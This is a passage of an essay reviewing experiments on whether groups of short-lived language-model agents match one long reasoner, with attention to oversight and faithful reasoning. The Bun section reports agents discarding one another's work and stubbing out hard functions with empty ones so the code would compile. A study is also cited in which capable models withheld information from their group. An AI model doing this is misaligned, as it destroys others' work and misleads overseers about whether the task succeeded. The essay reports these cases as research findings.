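Ought's *Updates* page lists no later experiments of this kind with people. The organisation moved on to forecasting and to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. It had never run a tree anywhere near as large as those Christiano described, so its results don't rule out that such trees would work. But they show that the overhead was already large on questions one person can answer in minutes.

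### A proof that everyone could follow

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". He invited anyone to help find an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which mathematicians had proved in 1991 with advanced tools from another field.

The theorem concerns something like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Each cell of an n-dimensional board has n coordinates, each equal to 1, 2 or 3. Three cells form a line if some coordinates stay fixed while the others all change together from 1 to 2 to 3. On an ordinary board, a player can fill up to six of the nine cells without completing a line. In six dimensions, the maximum is 450 of 729, or about 62%. The theorem implies that this share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and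 the same holds for boards with longer sides.

Gowers announced a solution within six weeks. The group published it under the collective pseudonym Polymath (2009) in *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*. It was the first elementary proof, and the first to give a bound on how many dimensions are enough.

The participants did not divide the problem among themselves. According to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), the guidelines encouraged a rapid exchange of informal ideas "rather than parallelisation of sub-tasks". People posted half-formed thoughts where everyone could read them. Gowers told Scientific American, in *Problem Solved, LOL*, that an approach that looks promising to one expert often looks obviously hopeless to another, so public comments can save weeks of work on an approach that won't succeed. Somebody who receives only a sub-question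 can't give this kind of help, because she doesn't know which approach it belongs to.

But the relay players could also read everything their predecessors had written, and it often didn't help them much. They had ten minutes to absorb it, while the mathematicians had weeks. The comparison suggests that a shared record helps people only if they have time to understand it. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* advise contributors to post when they could efficiently "hand the baton on", as in a relay, but most of the research discussion is expected to come from "full-time" participants who know all the progress so far.

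Polymath is also weak evidence that large groups do better than small ones. *ProofPeer* (2012) counts 27 collaborators, but according to Scientific American, six professional mathematicians did most of the work. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) found that a very active elite did 80% of the work across the Polymath projects. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that several other Polymath projects stalled after promising starts, when the ideas ran into obstacles and people lost interest.

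None of this tests short-lived agents. The six main contributors had years of training, remembered what they had read and tried, and could return to an idea the next day. They were closer to six agents that each reason at length and share notes. A fair test on the same theorem would have required each mathematician to leave for good after one comment.

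## Language models compared at equal budget

This kind of test is much easier to run on language models than on mathematicians, because an experimenter can end a model's context after every answer so that only its message remains. The budgets need to be equal because groups usually use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in groups of about eight, but the total kept rising in larger groups. Language models also tend to answer better when they use more tokens, whether they work alone or together. If a group beats a single agent while using five times the tokens, the result may show only that more computation helps.

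### What an unequal budget hides

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with results from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025). On average, one model answering once got 67.0% of questions right, and a majority vote among five copies' independent first answers got 74.7%. When the five copies went on to debate, they used more tokens and got 71.5%, about three points below the vote, so their gain over a single answer doesn't show that discussion helped.

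This suggests that a researcher can show that communication helps only by beating a baseline that used at least as many resources as the group. A baseline that matches the group while using no more resources is enough to show that communication doesn't help. The vote can serve as such a baseline because it used only the five answers that the debate had already produced. Beating the single answer doesn't show that communication helps, because that answer used far fewer resources than the debate.

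Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal. They can match thinking tokens, total tokens read and written, money spent, elapsed time or the number of model calls, but rarely all of these at once. For example, each agent in a group must read the question and the other agents' messages, which adds to the total tokens but not to the thinking tokens.

### One context or a fresh one for each sub-question

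*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the agents answering sub-questions don't share a context. One test question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model could ask what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is. In one version, it asked and answered these sub-questions in a single context. In another, it answered each in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question, then combined the answers. In a third, it reasoned step by step in ordinary prose.

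The researchers used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

| | Step-by-step prose | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

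Writing the reasoning as sub-questions barely reduced accuracy. Answering them in fresh contexts reduced it by another 3.8 points, with drops on all four collections. The same model got 79.7% when it was given worked examples and answered without reasoning, so answering in fresh contexts kept about a third of the benefit of reasoning in prose. Part of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. When one of these produced no useful answer, the model sometimes repeated it instead of rewording it.

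The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of shared context. With fresh contexts, the model drafted a list of sub-questions and revised it as answers arrived, but in a single context it wrote them one at a time. The researchers also didn't set a common token budget.

The other two rows measure *faithfulness*, which is how well the written reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. An overseer who reads the reasoning depends on its faithfulness. If a model gives the same answer after someone adds a mistake to its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The model's accuracy also fell sharply when the user's suggestion was wrong, even though the researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Fresh contexts reduced this effect because an agent that hasn't seen the suggestion can't be swayed by it.

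Fresh contexts didn't help with every hidden influence. When the correct answer in every worked example was "A", the three versions were about equally unaffected. Still, an overseer might reasonably accept a four-point loss in return for reasoning that is easier to trust.

Tran and Kiela made a related comparison with reasoning models from 2025, which were trained to think at length before answering. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, every agent that worked on part of a question also saw the whole question, and the researchers didn't measure faithfulness.

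### Five kinds of group on the same questions

Tran and Kiela tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections in which each answer requires several facts. They used only the MuSiQue questions that require a chain of four facts. Their published prompts contain no source documents, so the models apparently had to supply the facts themselves.

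A single agent and five kinds of group received the same limit on thinking tokens, from 100 to 10,000:

- **Sequential:** A planner splits the question into ordered steps. A different agent does each step and passes on its result.
- **Parallel subtasks:** A planner splits the question into independent parts, and agents work on them at the same time.
- **Roles:** Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each work on the whole question.
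- **Debate:** Two agents answer the whole question and then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** Several agents answer the whole question separately, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, another agent also gives the final answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both collections.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
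|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget except the lowest. At 10,000 tokens, the roles, debate and ensemble groups nearly matched it, but they used many more tokens because the single agent usually stopped long before the shared limit. With the open-weight models, these groups used between 2.6 and 4.5 times as many thinking tokens as the single agent.

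An overseer might be willing to use that much computation. But in all three of these designs, every agent works on the whole question. The two designs that split the question were still 3.9 and 2.7 points behind the single agent, even though with the open-weight models they also used more tokens. Extra computation therefore almost made up for using several agents, but not for dividing the question among them.

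Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue was one clear exception to the averages, with debate beating the ordinary single agent at every budget, for example by 44.4% to 41.3% at 1,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela also tried a single agent whose prompt told it to consider several interpretations before answering. This closed the gap at 2,000 tokens but not at 1,000. Their conclusion that a single agent always matches or beats the best group, except at the lowest budget, is therefore slightly too strong.

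### The closest match to a long reasoner

Tran and Kiela use the sequential group as their main comparison because it differs least from a single agent. Both follow one chain of steps, and each step can build on earlier results. But the single agent keeps all its thinking, while each agent in the group sees only the question, the plan and earlier agents' written results. The sequential group has no critics or second opinions that might hide the harm done by passing work on in messages.

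Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies this design as one agent thinking for longer, since each call builds on the earlier ones. That classification makes sense for measuring the effect of discussion. It makes less sense here, because each agent starts without its predecessor's thinking, much like a player in Ought's relays. Unlike those players, the agents start with a plan for the whole question.

The two approaches made different mistakes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 389 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly and the sequential group answered 337. The single agent was right on 124 questions that the group got wrong. The group tended to drift away from what these questions asked, and in 23 cases its thinking contained the right answer but its final answer didn't. On the 72 questions that only the group got right, it had considered about twice as many people,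 places and other entities as the single agent, which hadn't explored enough.

At least one of the two was right on 461 questions, or 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent alone. Someone who could recognise the right answer would therefore get more questions right by running both, although this would use more tokens.

The difference almost disappeared in a test without a limit on thinking. The single agent led by no more than 0.3 points with four of the five versions of Gemini tested, and by 3.9 points with the other. The newest version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential group. This test doesn't hold the budget equal, but it suggests that passing results in messages lowers a strong model's score only slightly on questions of this length if every agent has enough room to think.

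### Trouble with counting tokens

Groups did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither side can reason usefully with so few tokens. Judging by their detailed results, much of the groups' advantage probably came from extra thinking. The sequential group's lead averaged 2.1 points with the open-weight models, where the researchers could enforce the limit, and 12.7 points with the Gemini models, where they couldn't. Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide. When the researchers requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, its reported use averaged 84 tokens for the single agent and 281 for the group.

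The counts are also unreliable at higher budgets. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Google's service reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. The thinking it displayed averaged 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens, and its length barely changed when the limit rose from 1,000 to 10,000. It is unclear how much thinking the model did without displaying it.

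Tran and Kiela therefore compared the Gemini systems by requested budget, the only quantity they could control. The sequential group consistently displayed more thinking than the single agent at the same requested budget, so the problem probably didn't cause the single agent's lead. The single agent also led with the open-weight models, whose results are more reliable. At 1,000 tokens, it outscored the sequential group by 2.7 to 8.7 points in all four combinations of model and question collection.

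### Damaging the single agent's reasoning

Under the data processing argument, a group can win if a single agent uses its context badly enough. To test this, Tran and Kiela limited Qwen3 to 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue and replaced some of its thinking tokens with random ones before it wrote an answer. The single agent still beat the sequential group, 24.3% to 21.7%, when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the group won, 22.5% to 20.0%, when 70% were replaced.

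The group also scored about one point higher when the researchers masked 70% of the words. The single agent still scored higher when they deleted 70% of the words or inserted up to 30 irrelevant sentences. The group may have handled heavy damage better because its agents wrote down intermediate results, which gave later agents cleaner text to work from.

These runs imitate a long context poorly. The researchers replaced most of the model's reasoning with random words after it had finished, which doesn't happen when a model reads a long document. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, in which the context actually grew, is better evidence that a single agent's advantage can reverse.

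### Which tasks benefit from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that used tools such as web search and code execution rather than relying on memory alone. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). It compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *independent* groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. *Centralised* groups had a coordinator that divided the work and reviewed the results. In *decentralised* groups, the agents discussed the task among themselves. *Hybrid* groups had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents.

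| Task | Single agent | Best group | Design of the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

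All four kinds of group did better than the single agent in financial analysis and worse at crafting. In one example of financial analysis, separate agents looked at news, company filings and the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. The single agent went through its sources one after another and didn't cover enough of them.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses at crafting to steps that must happen in order. But in their example, a single agent can craft a wall in three actions: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The group of agents assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the job didn't need dividing, since looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. An agent in a question tree can answer an easy question itself, so the result is stronger evidence against forcing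 a group to split every task than against question trees.

Kim and colleagues gave the groups and the single agent the same maximum number of steps, but the groups still used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. The extra tokens make the groups' losses stronger evidence than their gains. A single agent with the same number of tokens might have closed part of the gap in financial analysis, where the groups did better.

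The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of language model, task and design. It suggests that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but their own results fit this only loosely. The best group improved on a single agent that already completed 63% of the office tasks, while a centralised group did much worse than a single agent that succeeded on only 34% of the command-line tasks. The two sets of computing tasks also had only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences are hard to interpret.

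The paper reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the groups give. A more direct measure is the number of failed tasks, which was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for groups as for a single agent. The difference between the designs still supports having a coordinator check the work.

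### More agents, more samples or more thinking

A group of agents can improve on a single answer even when communication doesn't help. In the *PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) paper, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore separates three ways to use extra computation: taking several independent answers, letting one agent think for longer, and letting agents read one another's work.

The paper re-examines nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of agents beat a single attempt and the study also reported the combined result of several independent attempts. In 53 of these, the group no longer led when compared with the combined attempts. Across all comparisons with either several independent attempts or a matched resource, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average. In the comparisons with a matched resource alone, they scored only 1.2 points lower.

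These averages don't show how often groups help in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't choose the nine by a systematic search. The nine include the experiments of Tran and Kiela and some of Kim and colleagues' results, so the audit doesn't independently confirm either. At least four of the studies test debate, in which agents discuss the same question, and provide little evidence about splitting questions into parts.

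In a new experiment, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated 250 general-knowledge and reasoning questions for three rounds. They gave 15 answers per question, but because they also read one another's messages, each debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. The debaters got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% with fewer tokens, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. All five debaters ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

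The experiment provides no useful evidence about longer thinking. The model had no special thinking mode, and it used slightly fewer tokens than usual when prompted to think more.

A second test divided the evidence among five agents, as a question tree would. Each agent had to choose among the same four candidates. They all saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six criteria that pointed to the right one. A single agent that saw everything was right 92.5% of the time and used an average of 777 tokens. The agents with divided evidence used about 23,600 tokens to debate and were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

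The problem was that the agents left out evidence, not that there was too much to send. Each agent needed to report only two extra criteria, but in just 6% of cases, all five mentioned everything that they alone had been given. Once all the agents favoured the wrong candidate, they rarely switched.

Debate beat a vote among agents with the same divided evidence, but agents that received messages about unrelated problems reached 24.8%. The advantage over voting therefore doesn't show that the agents learned anything from one another. The problems were artificial and the model was small, so the loss may be larger or smaller with stronger models.

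### Three groups of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues catalogued 14 types of failure in groups of language models. Kim and colleagues sort errors into three groups based on that catalogue: problems in how the system specifies the work, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify results.

The experiments above contain likely examples of each. The sub-questions that made no sense without the original question were badly specified. The agents that did not share their evidence were poorly aligned with the rest of the group. When Tran and Kiela's sequential group found the right answer but didn't report it, checking the final answer against the earlier work might have caught the mistake.

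In a question tree, a better prompt might fix a badly specified question, and extra agents can check results if the budget allows. Neither helps if nobody knows that a piece of evidence is missing.

### Groups that have had little practice

The groups in these experiments were much smaller than the trees Christiano described. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, and the debates in *PACE* used five. A planner or coordinator usually split the task once, and the workers didn't split their parts again. The experiments therefore measure the loss from a first split, but they don't test whether a deep tree can make up for that loss by solving problems no single agent could solve.

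The single agents didn't reason at great length either. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3 used an average of about 1,300 on FRAMES and 1,460 on MuSiQue. That is roughly a thousand words of thought, which is too little to test whether an agent benefits from the intuitions it retains while reasoning at length.

The two sides also differed in training. Developers had trained the reasoning models to think at length, but Tran and Kiela used only a short prompt to get their planners to split questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open whether a model trained to answer through sub-questions could keep the gain in faithfulness without losing accuracy.

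Some evidence suggests that training could help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* describes a test in which eight language models were told to maximise their group's revenue and could share information at no loss to themselves. Several of the more capable models still withheld information. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Small rewards for sharing reduced the problem, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that had done poorly because they lacked ability. Some of the losses in other experiments may therefore come from behaviour that developers can change. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also describes two coding models that did worse together than one did alone.

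Training could teach a model to write sub-questions that make sense on their own, to report evidence that other agents lack, and to leave easy tasks undivided. It would help less with knowledge that can't fit into a message or with steps that must be done in order.

*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn how to organise a group of agents. According to Tran and Kiela, it found that the benefit of using a group depends on the structure of the task and on how the group verifies its answers, and that groups aren't always better. Learned systems of this kind also need testing by people who didn't build them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that one of Ke and colleagues' methods for designing groups scored 8.9 points above the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit.

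## Tasks on which splitting the work wins

Most groups of agents in these comparisons had to decide for themselves how to divide a question, and many divided it badly or not at all. Some systems that split their work do far better than a single agent, and in most of those systems people had already worked out where to split it.

### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, the best language models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

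*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses a new agent for each move. The agent receives a written strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting arrangement, and a program passes both to the next agent.

Even if agents that start afresh at every move get only one move in 1,000 wrong, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is 0.999^1,000,000, or about one in 10⁴³⁴. MAKER therefore asks several agents for the same move and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other.

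Suppose the votes are independent and there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any series of votes that ends with the wrong answer three ahead, such as wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. Reversing every vote gives a series that ends with the right answer three ahead. The reversed series has three more right votes and three fewer wrong ones, so it is (0.999/0.001)³, or about 997 million, times as likely. The chance of accepting a wrong move is therefore about one in a billion, and a chain of a million moves fails about once in 1,000 runs.

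In general, if a vote is right with probability *p* and the required lead is *k*, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*).

The million-move chain would fail 63% of the time if each move required a lead of only two votes. Raising the lead from three to four would allow a chain a thousand times longer at the same risk of failure. With a lead of three, the first three votes settle nearly every move, so the whole run takes only a little over three million answers.

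Voting needs few attempts here because each vote covers a single move. If each agent had to produce 10,000 moves, about one attempt in 22,000 would contain no mistakes, so the system would need a huge number of attempts for the correct sequence to build up a lead in votes. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The system solved the full 20-disk puzzle without a mistake using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning. Errors in individual votes were not fully independent, however. On some moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system removed some of these shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens had been wrong roughly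 one time in ten.

Shared errors are the main danger in using this method elsewhere. If the model gave the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time on just one of the million moves, the run would fail at that move 77% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes would raise the failure rate to 98%, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often. This is a version of Wentworth's point that one bad sub-problem can ruin a whole project.

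People also did much of the thinking in advance. They defined a step as one move and gave every agent a strategy that solves the puzzle. Language models often suggest this well-known strategy themselves, but here the agents only had to carry it out. The agents also had no tools. An agent that could run code would need only a short program to list all the moves.

The puzzle suits short-lived agents because the arrangement of the disks contains everything the next agent needs to know about the earlier moves. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, legal ways to arrange 20 disks. Even with the previous move included, an agent can receive fewer than 10¹² different inputs, which is more than the 10⁸ Christiano thought probably safe but far fewer than the 10³⁰ he thought probably unsafe. MAKER therefore comes fairly close to low-bandwidth oversight, though on a task whose whole state fits into a short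 message. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that giving agents such narrow roles would make them easier to audit and contain.

### Inputs too large for one context

A single agent is at a disadvantage when the material doesn't fit into its context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the material in a programming session and give the main model only the length of the text, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls other models on the pieces, and the code can do this thousands of times in a loop. The answers go into named variables, so the main model can combine them without reading them all.

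This is close to Ought's proposal for agents that pass pointers to one another. The main difference is that the top-level agent keeps a history of its code and short extracts of the results, so it can change its plan as it learns more.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for most of the calls. The four tasks were answering questions about code, finding facts in 1,000 documents, labelling the entries in a long list and combining the labels, and finding pairs of entries that meet a condition. The scores are percentages, and the score for the last task accounts for both missing and wrong entries.

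| | Code | Documents | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the input in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming session, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

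GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they were far too long for its context of 272,000 tokens. The programming session scored 88.0 without calling any other model, so most of the improvement came from keeping the documents outside the context. Dividing the reading among agents added only 3.3 points. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, scored even higher, 94.0, when it kept the documents in a file.

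Calls to other models helped much more with the list and the pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every entry. Both inputs fit easily into GPT-5's context, so a single agent can fail at such tasks even when it has room for all the material. The calls let the main model's code have every entry read separately, whereas without them the model had to rely on tricks such as keyword searches. One level of calls cost about three times as much as GPT-5 alone on the list and twice as much on the pairs.

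The last two rows are among the few results on trees with more than one level. On the pairs, the score rose from 58.0 with one level to 65.5 with two and 76.0 with three, but this test had only 20 questions. On the other tasks, deeper trees didn't improve the score as much over one level. With Qwen3-Coder, the score on the list fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute this model's poorer results with deeper trees to its frequent coding mistakes, which each additional level can repeat.

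*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex tasks. Adding a second level, or using the method for simple searches, reduced accuracy and greatly increased the cost. In one example, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Deeper trees therefore don't reliably do better, even though the arguments for HCH depend on adding many levels.

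### A plan written by an expert

The same division of work can succeed or fail depending on who designs it. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) created 588 test problems about share trading. Each problem gives price tables for several companies and the transactions of two to six investors. The model must work out when each investor could have bought or sold a particular holding to reach a target profit or loss, and then say who could have done so first or last.

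The researchers wrote a plan for a group of agents. One agent reads the problem and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and dates, and a third calculates the price that investor needed. The third agent sees only the figures it needs for the calculation. An ordinary program runs these two steps for all the investors at once and compares the results.

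With GPT-5, the expert's group solved 96.5% of the problems, compared with 48.5% for a single agent and 57.0% for a majority vote among five single attempts. The group cost $555 to run and the vote cost $478, so extra spending can't explain much of the difference between them.

Six systems that automatically design groups of agents did much worse on the same problems. With GPT-5, they scored between 20.2% and about 63%, and the two that beat the vote cost roughly 2 and 2.5 times as much. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined these systems on this and other tests and found that they often didn't divide the work at all. In half of the cases examined, one system's final design just asked the same question three times and combined the answers. In another system, the agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases with GPT-5. These poor results are therefore weak evidence against splitting a question,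 though they suggest that software in 2026 was still poor at finding a good split.

The expert's plan wasn't enough for every model, because an agent has to be reliable at its small task before a good plan can help much. The plan raised gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, only from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o barely improved, from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it kept making mistakes in finding and calculating figures.

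The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from using separate agents, because the single agent lacked both the expert's plan and the program that compared the investors. The paper in one place describes the inputs as longer than 50,000 tokens, but its statistics give an average of about 4,300, which GPT-5 can read easily. A single agent that followed the same written procedure might have closed much of the gap.

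### Searching in many places

Several agents can also help a search because each can find something the others haven't seen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between agents can add information about the answer only if the agents' separate evidence contains information about it that their shared context doesn't. Agents can meet this condition by opening different web pages, but not by debating the same question from the same text.

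Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 that planned the research and gave separate tasks to workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, this group outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. When asked to name the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the group divided the task among its workers and succeeded, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

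Anthropic found that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and groups about fifteen times as many, so a group used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. This suggests that a large part of the group's 90.2% gain came from doing more work, and that a single agent using the same number of tokens would have been a much stronger competitor. The 80% figure can't be applied directly to the gain, however, because Anthropic measured the gain on a different test.

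Extra agents don't help with every search. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed set of documents, GPT-5 scored 83.9% by voting over five attempts, while the six automatically designed groups of agents that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested scored between 67.6% and 81.6%.

Workers also have to recognise what is worth reporting. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of the results give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. In a real search, workers can easily leave out facts that matter only together, like the two about the underpass in the house-hunting example. It is easier to see that a board member's name is worth reporting, because it is useful whatever the other workers find.

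### A lead agent and its notes

Anthropic's lead agent keeps track of the overall question and plan, while its workers are temporary. The main model in Zhang and colleagues' system has a similar role, and in the share-trading experiment an ordinary program does much of the tracking. These systems combine some of the continuity of a long reasoner with agents that each see only a small part of the task, so their success does not show that short-lived agents can succeed without something keeping track of the whole task.

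On long tasks, the lead agent has to continue from summaries of its own earlier work, so it is often less continuous than it looks. These summaries are also handoffs, so Anchan and Sen count them among the methods that incur the handoff tax, even though only one agent is involved.

This kind of relay worked for the agent that summarised as it read when most of the text could safely be forgotten, as in the search through 1,000 documents, where it scored 70.5. On the list and the pairs, where almost every entry mattered, any gain over GPT-5 alone was small enough that chance might explain it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, to save money, Zhang and colleagues had the very small GPT-5-nano write the summaries. But even a better summariser could leave out details that a later step turns out to need. Keeping the original text in a file avoids this problem.

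Comparing one agent with a group on long tasks may therefore amount to comparing two ways of leaving notes. Besides files and summaries, large software projects have tests that any agent can use to check whether its work is correct.

### Porting Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that they translated 535,496 lines of code in eleven days. He had expected the job to take a small team of engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

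Before translating the program, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents went through the code to work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, and recorded the answers in a shared table. Sumner read the guide and the table himself, then tried the method on three source files before applying it to all 1,448.

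At the busiest stage, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the project. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that code which had compiled without errors or warnings would release memory while another component was still using it, and then release it again.

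A fresh context helped with this kind of review. Sumner thought that an agent that had written code wanted it accepted, as a human author might. A reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning can't be persuaded by it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar benefit when agents answered sub-questions without seeing a user's wrong suggestion.

None of the translated code worked at first. The Rust compiler, which checks code before it can run, reported about 16,000 errors at one stage. The agents grouped these by component and divided them up. Once the program ran, they did the same with failing tests. Bun's tests contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version just as they had the Zig one. In the two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By 14 May, all the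 tests had passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor.

Several problems arose because the agents didn't see what the others were doing. Within two minutes of the main translation starting, agents were using commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had to forbid these commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Sumner also wanted to divide the program into about 100 components, but some of them depended on each other in circles, which couldn't be seen from any single file. He had agents work out where the affected code should go and write it down before others moved it.

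Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. In effect, he was a long reasoner overseeing the project. He already knew Bun better than almost anyone, having written its first version himself in a year. The translation deliberately kept the existing architecture, so the agents didn't have to design a program.

Sumner's account is also not a controlled experiment, because he didn't have a single agent attempt the same translation. Most of the evidence for the result comes from him. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found some outside support for Sumner's statement that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code now runs on the Rust version. Willison's copy contained Bun 1.4.0, when the latest official release was 1.3.14. This suggests that the translated program works well enough for a major product, though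 it doesn't show how many mistakes remain.

### When nobody supplies the split

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems it had to split itself. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another, and gave the model the same kind of programming session as before. In a second version, they also gave it hints on how to split the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

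| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | All |
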